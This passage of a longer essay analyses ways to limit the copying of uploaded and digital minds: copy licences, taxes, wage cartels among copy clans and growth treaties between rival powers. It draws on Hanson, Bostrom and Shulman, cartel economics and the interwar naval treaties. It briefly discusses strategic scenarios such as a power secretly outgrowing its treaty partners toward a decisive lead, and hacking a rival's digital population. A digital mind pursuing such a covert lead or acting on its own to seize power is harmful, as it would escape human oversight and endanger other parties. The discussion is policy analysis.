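An unlicensed copy is harder to deal with than an unlicensed fishing boat, whose nets the authorities can take, because the copy is a mind that may have done nothing wrong. Police who deleted pirated copies would be killing the victims. Hanson warned in 1994 that pirates who got hold of a single copy of an upload could turn it into millions of slaves, hidden away and forced to work under torture. Bostrom and Shulman say that software piracy could in such cases amount to kidnapping and human trafficking.

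De la Croix and Gosseries make a similar point about human births, insisting that fines for unlicensed children must not affect the children themselves, who are not responsible for having been born. Heer's idea of government purchases suggests one way to protect copies too. A state that found 10,000 pirated copies could let them live, keep the total within the cap by buying 10,000 licences on the market, and bill the pirate.

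But this would reward some offenders. Someone who mainly wanted more copies of himself could make them illegally and let the state legalise them. Confiscating profits wouldn't deter him if he wasn't seeking them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting the political power of copies that come from illegal mass replication, even though these have the same moral status as other minds, because this removes one reason for making them. They add that the threat of personal punishment may not deter groups whose members will sacrifice themselves for a common goal, so the penalty may have to target the goal or whoever created the group. Hanson also mentions holding all the copies in a family responsible for what any one of them does. If the punishment were a fine, the family could insure against it.

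A state could also pause an unlicensed copy, store it safely and restart it when a licence became available. That would deny the offender what he wanted without destroying anybody. Pausing might still seriously wrong the copy if the wait lasted a century and everyone it knew had changed or gone. It seems better than deletion, though a state that used it too freely would in effect be imprisoning copies for offences committed by the people who made them.

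### Should a government tax copies instead?

Hanson would rather not ration copies. In his 1994 paper, he says that politicians forced by voters to act should tax uploads and copies rather than forbid them, and give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. Total wealth would grow more slowly than without the tax, but faster than in a world with no uploads.

He also argues that a ban makes things worse when it ends. Computers would keep getting cheaper while politicians held uploading back, so the first uploads after the ban could copy themselves more cheaply and run faster from the start. Billions of copies of the first few dozen might fill almost every job before anyone else could compete. The transition would be more unequal and more sudden, and sudden changes carry a greater risk of war and unrest. This argument applies to a licensing scheme that issues nothing for twenty years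 and then collapses, but much less to one that issues a steady number of licences from the beginning.

He advises against keeping uploads apart from other people, for example by sending them into space or out to sea. He writes that violence is more common between groups that live separately, and that people who work and trade with one another rarely revolt along a single dividing line. He thinks especially heavy taxes on uploads might be unwise for the same reason. He points out in a footnote that his own tax, when counted per copy, takes money from the poor and gives it to the relatively rich.

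A tax would leave the number of copies to the market. If a copy costs 50 a year to run and the government taxes it another 40, people will keep making copies until wages fall to 90, leaving each copy with 50 after tax. There will be fewer copies than without the tax, but they will be just as poor. The government could not make them richer by returning the 40 to each copy, because that would cancel the tax and people would start making copies again.

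Mistakes would also do more harm under a tax than under a cap. If a government set the tax too low, it might find out only after the population had grown many times over, and it could not decently delete the extra minds. Issuing too few licences would lose some output, but the government could issue more the following month. This seems a good reason to prefer a cap wherever copying is fast, although a tax would be simpler to run, and setting it slightly wrong would matter less if copying were slow.

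Bostrom's scheme of taxing outsourcing and subsidising valued kinds of mind would influence what minds are like, whereas a licence mainly affects how many there are. A government could combine the two, for example by charging less for a licence to copy a mind with a rich inner life, if it could reliably tell which minds had one.

### What China's birth limits achieved

China ran the largest programme of compulsory birth limits in history, though without a market in permits. From 1973 its "later, longer, fewer" policy promoted later marriage, longer gaps between births and a limit of two children in cities and three in the countryside. The one-child policy followed in 1979. *Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China* (Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng, 2019) describes how officials enforced it between 1980 and 1983 through campaigns to fit contraceptive devices after a first birth,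 sterilise couples after a second and abort third pregnancies. Parents who exceeded their quota could lose 10 to 20 percent of their wages for 3 to 14 years.

Rural Chinese couples resisted the one-child policy, and the government partly gave way. By the end of 1989, 18 provinces allowed rural parents whose only child was a daughter to have a second child after several years. The party judged local officials on family planning above everything else, and *Formal comment on "Assessing the impact of the 'one-child policy' in China"* (Goodkind 2019) reports that both parents and officials understated births to escape penalties. A regulator of digital minds who gave inspectors targets for keeping numbers low might get false counts in the same way.

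Some of the penalties fell on the children, whom local rules could bar from public schools. According to *Navigating identity*, a study of Chinese women who grew up in adoptive families, the authorities withheld household registration if a family could not pay the fine, and without it a person could not get public schooling, healthcare or a marriage certificate. De la Croix and Gosseries want to rule out penalties of this kind.

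Researchers still dispute how much the one-child policy lowered the birth rate. *Are only-children different?*, a study of people born under the policy, reports that births per woman fell from 5.9 in 1970 to 2.7 in 1979, so most of the decline came before the one-child limit. Gietel-Basten and colleagues estimated what would have happened without each policy by building a "synthetic China", a weighted average of countries that resembled China before the policy began. Their comparison suggested that the 1973 policy greatly reduced births and that the one-child policy made no statistically significant difference.

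Daniel Goodkind, an independent researcher, thinks this badly understates the effect. Only 64 of 187 countries had enough data for the comparison, and these had lower birth rates on average than the rest. South Korea, which was growing richer unusually fast, made up three quarters of the synthetic China used to judge the one-child policy. Goodkind also argues that births would have rebounded in the 1980s without the stricter limit, because many women had put off having children and parents could no longer count on collective farms to support them in old age. He estimates that China would now have over half a billion more people if it had never restricted births.

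Goodkind's criticism of the comparison is convincing. His own figure for the one-child stage is less reliable, because he assumes that the birth rate would have bounced back to four children per woman, and few countries have ever seen a rebound that large. Both sides agree that the limits of the 1970s had a large effect. Goodkind also cites evidence that penalties mattered later on, with parents having 0.3 to 0.4 fewer children in areas where fines were twice as high.

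By the end of China's one-child policy, many couples no longer wanted the children they were allowed. When China relaxed the rules in 2013, only 1.45 million of 11 million eligible couples applied to have a second child, according to *Recent trend and correlates of induced abortion in China*. Regulators of digital minds could not expect demand to fall in this way. Uploads who want copies pass that wish on to their copies, so demand for licences would grow under any system that let the keenest buyers have them.

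Copying is also easier to hide than a pregnancy, which lasts nine months and is usually visible to neighbours. Goodkind writes that the limits of the 1970s worked partly because officials could easily monitor pregnancies on collective farms, and that enforcement weakened when the farms broke up. Copy licences might likewise work fairly well while most digital minds ran in a few large data centres, but much less well once anyone could run one at home. Inspectors would then need a way to search private hardware, as they would under treaties between powers.

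### Would licensing be a form of slavery?

Hanson objects on moral grounds to strict control of digital minds. In 1994 he warned against treating uploads as property or as non-human slaves. He has since argued that keeping digital minds servile, and stopping their cultures from departing from ours, looks a lot like slavery. He says we teach our children while they are young and then leave them free to change the culture as adults, and he sees no reason to give digital descendants less freedom.

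Bostrom and Shulman hold that if an AI can give informed consent, no one should put it to work without that consent. But they don't think consent is enough. If employers want compliant workers, one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass whose members had all agreed to their treatment. Makers could also design minds to consent to misery, and pirated copies would not have consented to anything. A world with no limits on copying could therefore contain far more minds in something like slavery than a world with licences.

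They compare limits on reproduction to campaign finance laws, which restrict what billionaires may spend on political speech because their money lets them buy so much more of it than other people can. On this view, freedom to reproduce has to change when one person can have a million adult children in a year.

Hanson's objection is much stronger against enforced servility than against licensing. A licence limits the creation of new people and can leave existing ones free to live, work and think as they like. But enforcement could bring back some of the servility, because searching a computer that houses a mind comes close to searching the mind itself. Bostrom and Shulman say that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, and that the rules may even have to cover harms inside an AI's private thoughts, since an AI might create and abuse other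 minds there.

If a government solves the voting problem by denying votes to every copy, the minds subject to the licensing rules will have no say in them, and humans could tighten the rules whenever it suited them. A scheme would be easier to defend if each licensed copy became a full citizen and only illegal mass replication led to reduced political rights. The government would then have to issue few enough licences that existing citizens would accept the newcomers as voters.

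### Where a licence stops

A government can enforce copy licences only in the territory it controls. If a licence costs 2,000 at home and copying is free in the next country, copying a mind there saves 2,000. A tighter cap raises the price of a licence, so it gives people more reason to copy abroad. Licences also do nothing to slow a rival power that never adopted them.

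## Would the owners of copies limit their own numbers to keep wages up?

Copy licences need a government to enforce them. But the owners of copies might voluntarily make fewer, because every extra copy of a skilled worker lowers what the others can earn. Hanson thought in 1994 that such restraint would usually fail.

### The contract lawyer's choice

Hanson gives the example of an uploaded contract lawyer who might let somebody else pay for a copy of her. The copy would start without her job, possessions or spouse.

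A person would plausibly agree to be copied if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. That requires the copy's wage, plus interest on any money it started with, to cover some minimum standard of living. She may also enjoy the copy's company or dislike the competition, but these feelings only lower or raise the wage at which she would agree.

The copy then gets the same offer and gives the same answer, so copying continues until the wage for contract law falls to the lowest that she or any similar upload will accept. Other lawyers cannot prevent this by refusing to be copied, because a few willing minds are enough to set the wage for the whole trade. Many of the original lawyers lose their work to copies of one person. Trades in which no upload has experience are exposed too, because lenders would pay for copies to learn any trade whose wage covered the cost of training.

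Hanson says in a footnote that "a few" means enough uploads that they can't effectively conspire to keep their wages high. He also suggests that some families of copies might "formally centralize" their decisions about copying, so that no member could make another copy on its own. He compares trained uploads to software, which can sell for far more than it costs to run because the price must also cover development.

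A family like this would be a copy clan acting as a supply cartel. Its output would be its copies' work, the price would be their wage, and the unit cost would be a copy's hardware and upkeep.

### What a clan gains by holding back

Suppose a copy costs 50 a year to run and will work for that much. Employers would pay 250 a year for the first contract lawyer, and the wage falls by 1 for every thousand lawyers added. If anyone may make copies, their number grows until 200,000 lawyers earn 50 each. A single clan that controlled the trade would make the most money with 100,000 lawyers earning 150 each, which leaves 10 million a year after running costs.

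Each copy would have a reason to break the clan's rule. If one secretly makes another lawyer and keeps the new copy's earnings, it gains 100 a year after costs. The wage falls by 0.001 a year for each of the 100,000 others, so the clan loses about as much as the cheat gains, but the cheat bears almost none of that loss. If all the copies did this, the wage would soon fall back to 50.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes clans that could avoid the problem. These clans, called superorganisms, are groups of uploads whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. A superorganism could save one mind in a state whose loyalties it had tested thoroughly, copy that state for each job, and delete every copy before experience changed its values. It could then refrain from excess copying and keep the profit without help from courts. The profit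 could pay for costly experiments in training better workers, which would earn little if the improved minds copied themselves freely.

Members would have to accept deletion. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers in which more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. He notes that this is weak evidence of how copies would feel about other copies of the same original. But someone who cared equally about two of her copies would want them to care about each other, and could train them to do so.

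Hanson is less confident that copies would get along. He expects some families to be very loyal and others to fight constantly, and he thinks a member of a million-copy family would try hard to be different from the rest. Shulman would presumably reply that selection favours the loyal families. They can use a fresh copy at its daily peak for every short task, which he thinks might multiply productivity severalfold.

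This kind of loyalty would make the wage cartel more stable but less attractive as a limit on replication, because a clan can get round its own limit on running copies, as it can a licence, by constantly deleting copies and replacing them.

### How patient must rival clans be?

If loyal clans share a trade, the main risk is that one clan will cheat another. Economists' standard model of this problem assumes *n* clans with equal skills and costs, each choosing how many copies to run. They agree to divide equally the total number of copies that is most profitable for the group. If one clan exceeds its quota, the others abandon the agreement for good, and each clan then runs the number that is most profitable for itself, given what the others are doing.

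With two clans, each runs 50,000 lawyers under the agreement and earns a surplus of 5 million a year. A clan that cheats does best by running 75,000, which lowers the wage to 125 and raises its surplus to 5.625 million. Once the agreement ends, each clan runs about 66,700 and earns about 4.44 million. If the other clan takes a year to respond, cheating therefore gains 0.625 million once and then costs about 0.556 million every year after that.

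Whether that is worth doing depends on the discount factor, written *δ*, which is the value today of one unit of money due one period from now. A period here is the time the others take to notice cheating and respond. Two clans will cooperate if 0.625 is no more than 0.556 × *δ* / (1 − *δ*), which requires *δ* to be at least 0.53. For *n* clans the condition is

*δ* ≥ (*n* + 1)² / ((*n* + 1)² + 4*n*).

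The discount factor is e^(−*rτ*), where *r* is the interest rate and *τ* is the length of a period. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the factor for a one-year period is 0.95. If investors could double their money every month, as they might in a very fast digital economy, the factor for a three-month period would be only 0.125, so even two clans would cheat.

| Clans | Quota for each | Wage after cooperation ends | Lowest workable discount factor | Longest workable delay if money doubles monthly |
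|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50,000 | 117 | 0.53 | 28 days |
| 10 | 10,000 | 68 | 0.75 | 13 days |
| 100 | 1,000 | 52 | 0.96 | less than 2 days |

The last column applies only if the trade stays the same size. If its profits also doubled every month, their growth would offset the discounting, and the clans would have much more reason to cooperate. However, in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, a survey of research on cartels, the economists Levenstein and Suslow (2006) cite evidence that collusion is most likely in markets with moderate growth. One explanation is that rapid growth creates uncertainty and attracts new producers.

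Hanson points out that interest rates seem smaller to a fast mind, which makes waiting less attractive. But fast minds could also check on each other more often, and if impatience and checking both sped up a thousandfold, the discount factor between checks would stay the same. Cooperation would be harder to sustain if minds became faster while checking still depended on something slow, such as a visit to a data centre.

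Loyal clans would make these conditions much easier to meet. If 100,000 lawyers each decided independently, the formula would require a discount factor above 0.9999, compared with 0.53 for two clans.

Clans that are too impatient for the full cartel wage may still manage a smaller increase. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) proves that two sellers who set prices need more patience to sustain a higher agreed price. The same is true of quotas. Two clans with a discount factor of 0.4 could not keep the wage at 150, but they could keep it at about 141 by running roughly 54,000 copies each.

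The clans must also be able to tell when someone has cheated. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) considers producers who see only the market price, which also moves at random as demand changes. When there are many producers, one cheat barely affects the price, so collusion may be impossible. But *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) finds that learning algorithms competing over quantities can settle on collusion if they are patient, remember enough of the past and can observe each other fairly accurately. A few clans might therefore keep wages up without negotiating a quota.

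### What one outsider can do

The formula covers only the clans already in the trade. Suppose an outsider trains an equally good lawyer and can rent as much hardware as it likes. At a wage of 150, each of its copies would earn 100 a year more than it cost. If those copies were as willing to multiply as Hanson's lawyer, they would add another 100,000 and bring the wage back to 50, even if every member of the cartel kept its promise.

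An outsider that limited its own numbers would do less damage. It would earn most by adding 50,000 copies, which would lower the wage to 100. A second outsider could still profit by adding 25,000, which would lower the wage to 75. If the cartel kept its numbers steady, each new outsider would halve the gap between the wage and the cost, and after five outsiders the wage would be only about 3 above cost.

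A cartel could start a price war to drive an outsider away. Levenstein and Suslow describe a study of 47 attempts to enter routes held by merchant shipping cartels. A typical price war lasted three months, halved shipping prices to the ports the entrant served, and deterred some smaller and financially weaker firms. This tactic might work less well on a clan of digital lawyers. Shipowners have to pay for idle ships, but the clan could put its copies in storage and restart them when wages recovered.

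A lasting cartel would therefore need to control something that outsiders cannot do without. This could be hardware, if a few clans owned nearly all the factories that make it, or the right to train new minds, perhaps through a state licensing scheme. High training costs would also protect the cartel to some extent. If it cost 20 million to train a new lawyer from scratch, an outsider borrowing at 5 percent would owe a million a year in interest. The first outsider would earn 2.5 million a year before interest and could cover this, but the second would earn only 625,000 and would stay out.

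Theft would remove that protection, because a pirate with one stolen copy would have the skill without paying for the training. Shulman expects the incentive for piracy to be far greater than it is for today's software, since upload labour would make up a much larger share of business spending.

### How long have real cartels lasted?

Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels lasted about five years on average across a range of studies. Many broke up within a year, others lasted five to ten years, and a few lasted decades. They also examined case studies of 19 industries, covering 50 periods of collusion. New producers ended just over a third of these periods, failed bargaining ended about a quarter, and cheating ended fewer than a tenth.

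Larger samples give less support to the idea that entry matters more than cheating. In these samples, cheating and disagreements between members are counted together, and they usually account for more breakdowns than new producers and substitute products do. The case studies separate cheating from disagreements, but researchers chose those industries partly because good records survived or their history was interesting.

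A later paper, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010), studied 81 international cartels convicted in the United States or Europe since 1990. They lasted 8.1 years on average, and almost 80 percent ended with action by antitrust authorities. Clans belonging to independent powers might face no such authority, so their cartels could last longer. But cartels also end without prosecution. A sample of legal Japanese export cartels, which the government actively supported, lasted ten years on average.

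The number of members had no measurable effect on how long the 81 cartels lasted, although the formula suggests it should. One reason may be that large groups form cartels only when they have some way to manage them, such as the trade associations that many of the larger cartels relied on. The evidence fits the theory better on impatience, since cartels were more likely to break up when a member earned too little to cover its interest payments. This suggests that a cartel would be less stable among clans whose copies had all borrowed to buy their hardware.

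Successful cartels seldom relied on the permanent retaliation in the model. About a third of the 81 cartels had agreed in advance how to compensate members who sold less than their share, and these were less likely to collapse. In the vitamin A cartel, for instance, a firm that had sold well over its quota by the end of the year had to buy vitamins from the others. Similarly, a clan with too much legal work could pass some to a clan with too little.

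### How new producers broke the vitamin C cartel

*Measuring the Incentive to Collude* (Igami and Sugaya, 2021) examines cartels that the Swiss drug company Roche organised with 20 other vitamin makers around 1990. The firms fixed each member's share of world sales by weight. Every three months, managers met to check their reported sales against government trade statistics.

The vitamin C cartel should have been stable according to the simple formula, which requires four equal firms to have a discount factor of at least 0.61. Igami and Sugaya considered an annual discount factor of about 0.8 reasonable, which is about 0.95 over the three months between checks.

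But researchers at a Chinese government laboratory had discovered a way to make vitamin C that was cheaper and also worked on a smaller scale. China tightly controlled exports during the 1980s, but in the 1990s its government encouraged state firms to produce more and supported private ones. By 1995 more than 20 producers had entered the market, and the vitamin C cartel collapsed that August. The cartels for vitamins A and E, which had no comparable rivals, continued until American authorities prosecuted them in 1999.

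Entry seems to have weakened the cartel partly by making cooperation less worthwhile for its members. Igami and Sugaya estimate that by the time the cartel collapsed, its members probably no longer had enough future profit at stake to outweigh the gains from cheating. Slower growth in demand also contributed. Blumberg (2022) writes in *Collusion Course*, an article about the study, that the cartel might have survived either problem alone.

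Cartels with better control over entry have lasted much longer. The De Beers diamond cartel, which controlled distribution and brought in new producers, lasted about a hundred years before it first broke down. American salt producers in the nineteenth century tried many ways of fixing prices, some with help from state governments, but each attempt failed within a year or two because others could too easily start making salt.

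Copying looks more like the salt business wherever hardware is for sale and training is cheap. It would resemble the diamond business only if a few owners controlled the hardware or the trained minds.

### Who pays for the higher wage?

In the example, raising the wage from 50 to 150 costs employers of lawyers 15 million a year. The cartel receives 10 million of this, and the other 5 million is the value of useful work that nobody does any more. Employers would therefore have good reason to help an outsider train a rival lawyer. In 2002 the computer maker Dell suspected some of its memory-chip suppliers of acting like a cartel and announced that it would buy from more suppliers.

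If every trade formed a cartel, the copies would lose some of their gains to higher prices, because lawyers and engineers, for example, would have to pay more for each other's work. The copies might not receive the higher wages at all, since a superorganism could give each worker just enough to run on and spend the rest on its shared aims.

Those aims could include more copying. The cartel prevents the copying of 100,000 lawyers, but other trades can use the hardware those lawyers would have needed. The clan's surplus of 10 million a year could also pay the running costs of 200,000 minds doing other work. A wage cartel limits the number of workers in one trade, and it could fund more minds than it prevents. To limit the total number of minds, the owners would have to restrict hardware, and they would need the agreement of every power able to build it.

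## Could rival powers agree to limit their growth?

Limiting the total number of minds would require a growth treaty, in which the powers that control territory and hardware promise one another to stay within a limit. The promises would have to be mutual because a power that restrains itself alone lets its neighbours outgrow it. In Wiblin and Shulman's podcast interview about economies run by AI, Carl Shulman imagines that the United States restricts the building of factories and power plants while the United Arab Emirates allows it. He expects the Emirates to go ahead if building could multiply incomes there a hundredfold, and he expects their example to push stricter countries to relax their rules.

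### Limiting size, growth or the ratio

A treaty could limit each power's size, its growth rate, or its size relative to the others. Suppose two powers start with 50 and 30 units of hardware and both keep to the treaty for ten years.

| The treaty fixes | Hardware after ten years |
|---|---|
| Size, at the starting level | 50 and 30 |
| Growth, at 7 percent a year | 98 and 59 |
| The ratio, at 5 to 3, while both powers double every year | 51,200 and 30,720 |

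In the last row, neither power has broken the treaty. If safety depends on relative size, each is as safe from the other as it was at the start. But together they now run 1,024 times as much hardware, which needs 1,024 times as much energy unless it has become more efficient. If they have filled it with new minds, income per mind may be as low as it would have been without a treaty. So a treaty that fixes only the ratio protects the balance of power but not the resources the powers are using up. A limit on the growth rate does little better, since hardware growing at 7 percent a year still multiplies a thousandfold in about a century.

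A cap on size would protect resources, but the parties would have to agree on how much is enough. They may be able to base a figure on how much energy people can use without overheating the Earth. Shulman puts present human energy use at around 10¹³ watts, and the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere at about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts. He estimates that capturing 5 or 10 percent of this sunlight would come close to the heat limit. That would be about a million watts per person, enough to run 50,000 digital minds for each human if computers became as efficient as brains.

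Shulman suggests that states might then divide the right to emit heat into quotas, based on population, past economic contribution or some mixture. He proposes this as a way to distribute wealth, not to limit copying, but the quotas would together set an absolute cap on heat emissions. The cap would restrain no one until energy use reached it, which would take only about ten more doublings. It also would not apply beyond the atmosphere, and Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system offers about two billion times as much energy.

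### Why it is hard to promise not to grow

A power that cheats on a growth treaty can use its extra hardware to make more hardware, so its gain compounds and lasts after the treaty ends. If it reaches a decisive lead before the others respond, nobody will be able to punish it. A clan that cheats on a wage cartel, by comparison, gains only until the others respond.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon describes a similar problem between two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated meetings can sustain a cartel because its members can punish cheating later, but they don't help here because a gunslinger who is shot in the back can't retaliate.

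Fearon asks more broadly why states ever fight. War is costly, so there should always be some division of what they are fighting over that both sides would prefer to a war. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a state may have no way to assure others that it will keep to a deal once it grows stronger. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power has to be before this leads to war.

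Suppose two equal and patient powers could fight a war that would destroy a fifth of everything they own. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining 80 percent, so each can expect 40 percent from a war, while an equal split would give each 50 percent. But one power is growing, and soon its chance of winning will be 80 percent. It will then expect 64 percent from a war, so it can demand that much and leave the other with 36. The other power does better by fighting now for an expected 40. If the growing power's chance of winning were going to rise only to 70 percent, it could demand 56, and the other would accept 44 rather than fight.

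In general, the declining side attacks if

Δ × (1 − *d*) > *d*,

where Δ is the rise in its rival's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction that a war would destroy. In the example the growing power would also gain from a binding promise to split everything equally, since 50 is better than the 40 it can expect from a war. It just has no way to bind itself.

Fearon stresses that neither side has to be greedy or mistaken for a war to start. The declining state fears the terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Fearon thinks this made them more willing to risk a war, though he doubts that it caused the war by itself.

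A growth treaty could remove this reason for war by keeping the chances of winning even, but only if both sides expected it to last. Fearon mentions that the growing side could instead hand over some of the sources of its strength. In older European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make compensating gains, and sometimes did. Similarly, a power that had grown to 120 units of hardware while its rival stayed at 100 could restore equality by handing over 10.

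This should work best when power can be transferred in small amounts. Powell discusses a later model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over land that also helps them fight. They avoid war as long as each concession changes the odds of winning only slightly, but they may fight over a mountain pass or a river that would change the odds a lot at once. States could hand over computers a few racks at a time, but transferring the only factory able to make the best chips would cause a large shift, like giving up the mountain pass. Fearon's example is Finland, which refused in 1939 to give Stalin a few tiny islands near Leningrad because it feared he would use the advantage to press for more. The result was a war that both sides had wanted to avoid.

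### Would the losing side race or attack?

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that powers may be more likely to race for overwhelming military dominance than to launch a destructive attack straight away. Powell's condition gives this some support, because if a war would destroy half of everything, no change in the odds of winning is large enough to make attacking worthwhile, even for a power that would be certain to lose a later war.

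But they add that a dominant power may be able to coerce others with little loss to itself, which would make agreement less likely. In Powell's model, a weak power keeps something only because attacking it would still hurt the attacker. If the dominant power could take everything without loss, the weak one would do better to fight early, however destructive the war. War might also destroy less than it does today. Bostrom and Shulman note that killing a human population ruins a country's economy, whereas an attacker who hacked or replaced a population of digital minds could keep the hardware and put it to work.

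In Powell's model, a declining power can only fight or submit, but a real one could also try to grow faster. A power that thinks it can keep up seems likely to race, while one that is sure of losing might consider attacking. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to states trying to build superintelligent AI. It argues that the commitment problem in particular creates a significant risk of war before any state succeeds.

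### How long the others have to respond

Suppose two equal powers have agreed to stay at their present size, and one of them secretly starts doubling. After *n* doublings it is 2ⁿ times as large as the other. If a lead of *L* to 1 is decisive, the honest power must notice and respond within

*n* = log₂(*L*) doublings.

For a lead of 3 to 1, that is about 1.6 doublings.

| Decisive lead | Doublings | If the cheater doubles yearly | If it doubles monthly |
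|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 1.0 | 12 months | 4 weeks |
| 3 to 1 | 1.6 | 19 months | 7 weeks |
| 10 to 1 | 3.3 | 40 months | 14 weeks |
| 20 to 1 | 4.3 | 52 months | 19 weeks |

The 3 to 1 threshold is an assumption, since nobody knows what lead would be decisive between digital powers. North Korea deters a neighbour with twenty times its output, which suggests that the threshold could be much higher. Still, raising it from 3 to 20 adds fewer than three doublings, so slower growth gives the honest power far more time than stronger defences do.

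The time limit covers the whole response, including any delay before the honest power can grow again. Suppose the cheater doubles every month. If the honest power takes three weeks to notice, one week to decide what to do and four weeks to restart its factories, the cheater's lead will have reached about 3.6 to 1.

If one power cheats on a growth treaty, the other can't restore equality by leaving. Suppose the cheater has twice as much hardware when it is caught. If both powers then double their hardware every month, the cheater keeps its 2 to 1 lead. The threat of withdrawal may therefore deter a power that mainly values the treaty, but it won't deter one that would be happy with that lead permanently. To restore equality, the honest power would have to make the cheater give up its extra hardware before becoming too weak to insist.

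The parties could also put down deposits that they would lose if they cheated. Assadi reports that Jon Hovi and his collaborators have proposed this for environmental treaties, since countries may refuse to pay a fine afterwards. But a deposit worth a fifth of a power's hardware would cover the cheater's gains for only about three months if its hardware doubled every year, or eight days if it doubled every month. A cheater with a decisive lead could also take its deposit back.

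A third power of equal size lengthens or shortens the time limit, depending on whose side it takes. If it joins the honest power, the cheater must grow to six times its original size to outnumber them 3 to 1. This takes one more doubling than with two powers, so they have 31 months at yearly doubling or 11 weeks at monthly doubling. If the third power secretly cheats too, the two cheaters start with a combined lead of 2 to 1 and need only about 0.6 of a doubling to reach 3 to 1. The honest power then has 7 months at yearly doubling or 18 days at monthly doubling.

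### The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930

The main precedent is the attempt to limit navies between the world wars. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the leading naval powers stop building battleships, scrap many of those they had and keep their fleets to a fixed ratio. Five powers signed a treaty three months later. Its text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set these limits in tons:

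| | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

The treaty thus fixed both absolute size and a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3 between the three largest navies. It limited other warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit how many a country could build.

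Japan had good reasons to accept a smaller fleet. Its chief delegate, Tomosaburō Katō, saw that the Americans would have to shrink their own navy in return, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. He also obtained a ban on new fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. A U.S. Naval Institute history of the treaties explains that an American fleet crossing the ocean without forward bases would arrive weaker, so the ban gave Japan some defensive advantage to make up for its smaller fleet.

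American code-breakers also helped by reading Japanese cables, which confirmed press reports of the ratio Tokyo would accept. This avoided the other main obstacle to agreement in Fearon's paper, each side's incentive to misrepresent its strength and its willingness to fight. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan could not easily correct the Russians, because they had no reason to believe its claims, and revealing its plans would have made them less likely to work. Powers negotiating over digital minds might have the same difficulty if their strength came from secret software.

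For about five years the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 seemed to work very well. Governments scrapped the ships they had promised to scrap and cut their naval budgets. But admirals turned to whatever the treaty still allowed, which let them evade its purpose without breaking it. Britain started building almost twice as much warship tonnage as the United States and Japan combined. The head of the American navy asked for modernised battleships, longer-range submarines, more carrier aircraft, and 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns, the largest the treaty permitted. Powers that agreed to cap their hardware could similarly get round the cap by improving their software.

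A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to limit smaller warships, mainly because the British and Americans disagreed about cruisers. The powers met again in London in 1930 and agreed not to begin any replacement battleships before 1937 (*International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, NavWeaps). The Japanese navy wanted 70 percent of American strength in smaller warships. Negotiators offered 69.75 percent overall but little more than 60 percent in heavy cruisers, which admirals on both sides considered essential. To make this easier for Japan to accept, the United States agreed to finish its last heavy cruisers slowly, so that Japan would still have about 72 percent of American heavy cruiser strength in 1935.

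A difference of ten percentage points in relative size could also matter in a growth treaty. If a 3 to 1 size advantage is decisive and the stronger power cheats by doubling every year, a rival that starts at 60 percent of its size has about 10 months to respond, while one that starts at 70 percent has about 13.

### Why Japan left

Japan's prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, was fatally shot over the London compromise, six weeks after he got it approved with the emperor's help despite Admiral Kanji Katō's objections. Katō's faction then drove supporters of the treaties out of influential posts in the navy. In Powell's model of domestic rivalry, a ruling faction may prefer war if fighting makes it more likely to stay in power, even when the country as a whole would gain from peace. Something similar could happen within a power made up of several copy clans.

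Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it was leaving the Washington naval treaty. Time magazine reported that the Washington and London treaties would both end on 31 December 1936. At another conference in London, Japan demanded equality with the two largest navies, and its delegates walked out in January 1936 when the other powers refused.

According to the Naval Institute's history, Japan's admirals were not solely to blame. Navies had become a measure of national status, so Japan found a formal ratio of 5 to 3 hard to tolerate. Governments had also stopped seeing arms spending as a waste and started using it to revive their economies. American and British leaders thought they could win a naval race, so they did little to prevent one. "So now for a naval race!" declared the *Los Angeles Times*. According to the historian Stephen Pelz, the race ended with the attack on Pearl Harbor.

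The naval powers had an easier task than the parties to a growth treaty would have. They limited only their weapons, so their economies could grow as fast as before. Battleships are also large and take years to build. The limits still lasted less than 15 years. Japan left openly and gave two years' notice, but in a fast digital economy, a power that doubled every month would be nearly 17 million times as large after two years. Notice would protect the other powers only if they could be sure that the departing power was keeping to the limit until the notice period ended.

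### Current calls to pace AI

Negotiated limits on AI have become a practical question. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and in September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing for a controlled pace. The United States and China have also agreed to a dialogue on AI. None of this commits either country to a cap, but it may show whether rivals can negotiate one.

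These efforts concern developing more capable AI, not copying it. A treaty that stopped companies from training better systems would still let them run a billion copies of the ones they had, and a cap on the number of copies would still let them replace every copy with a better one.

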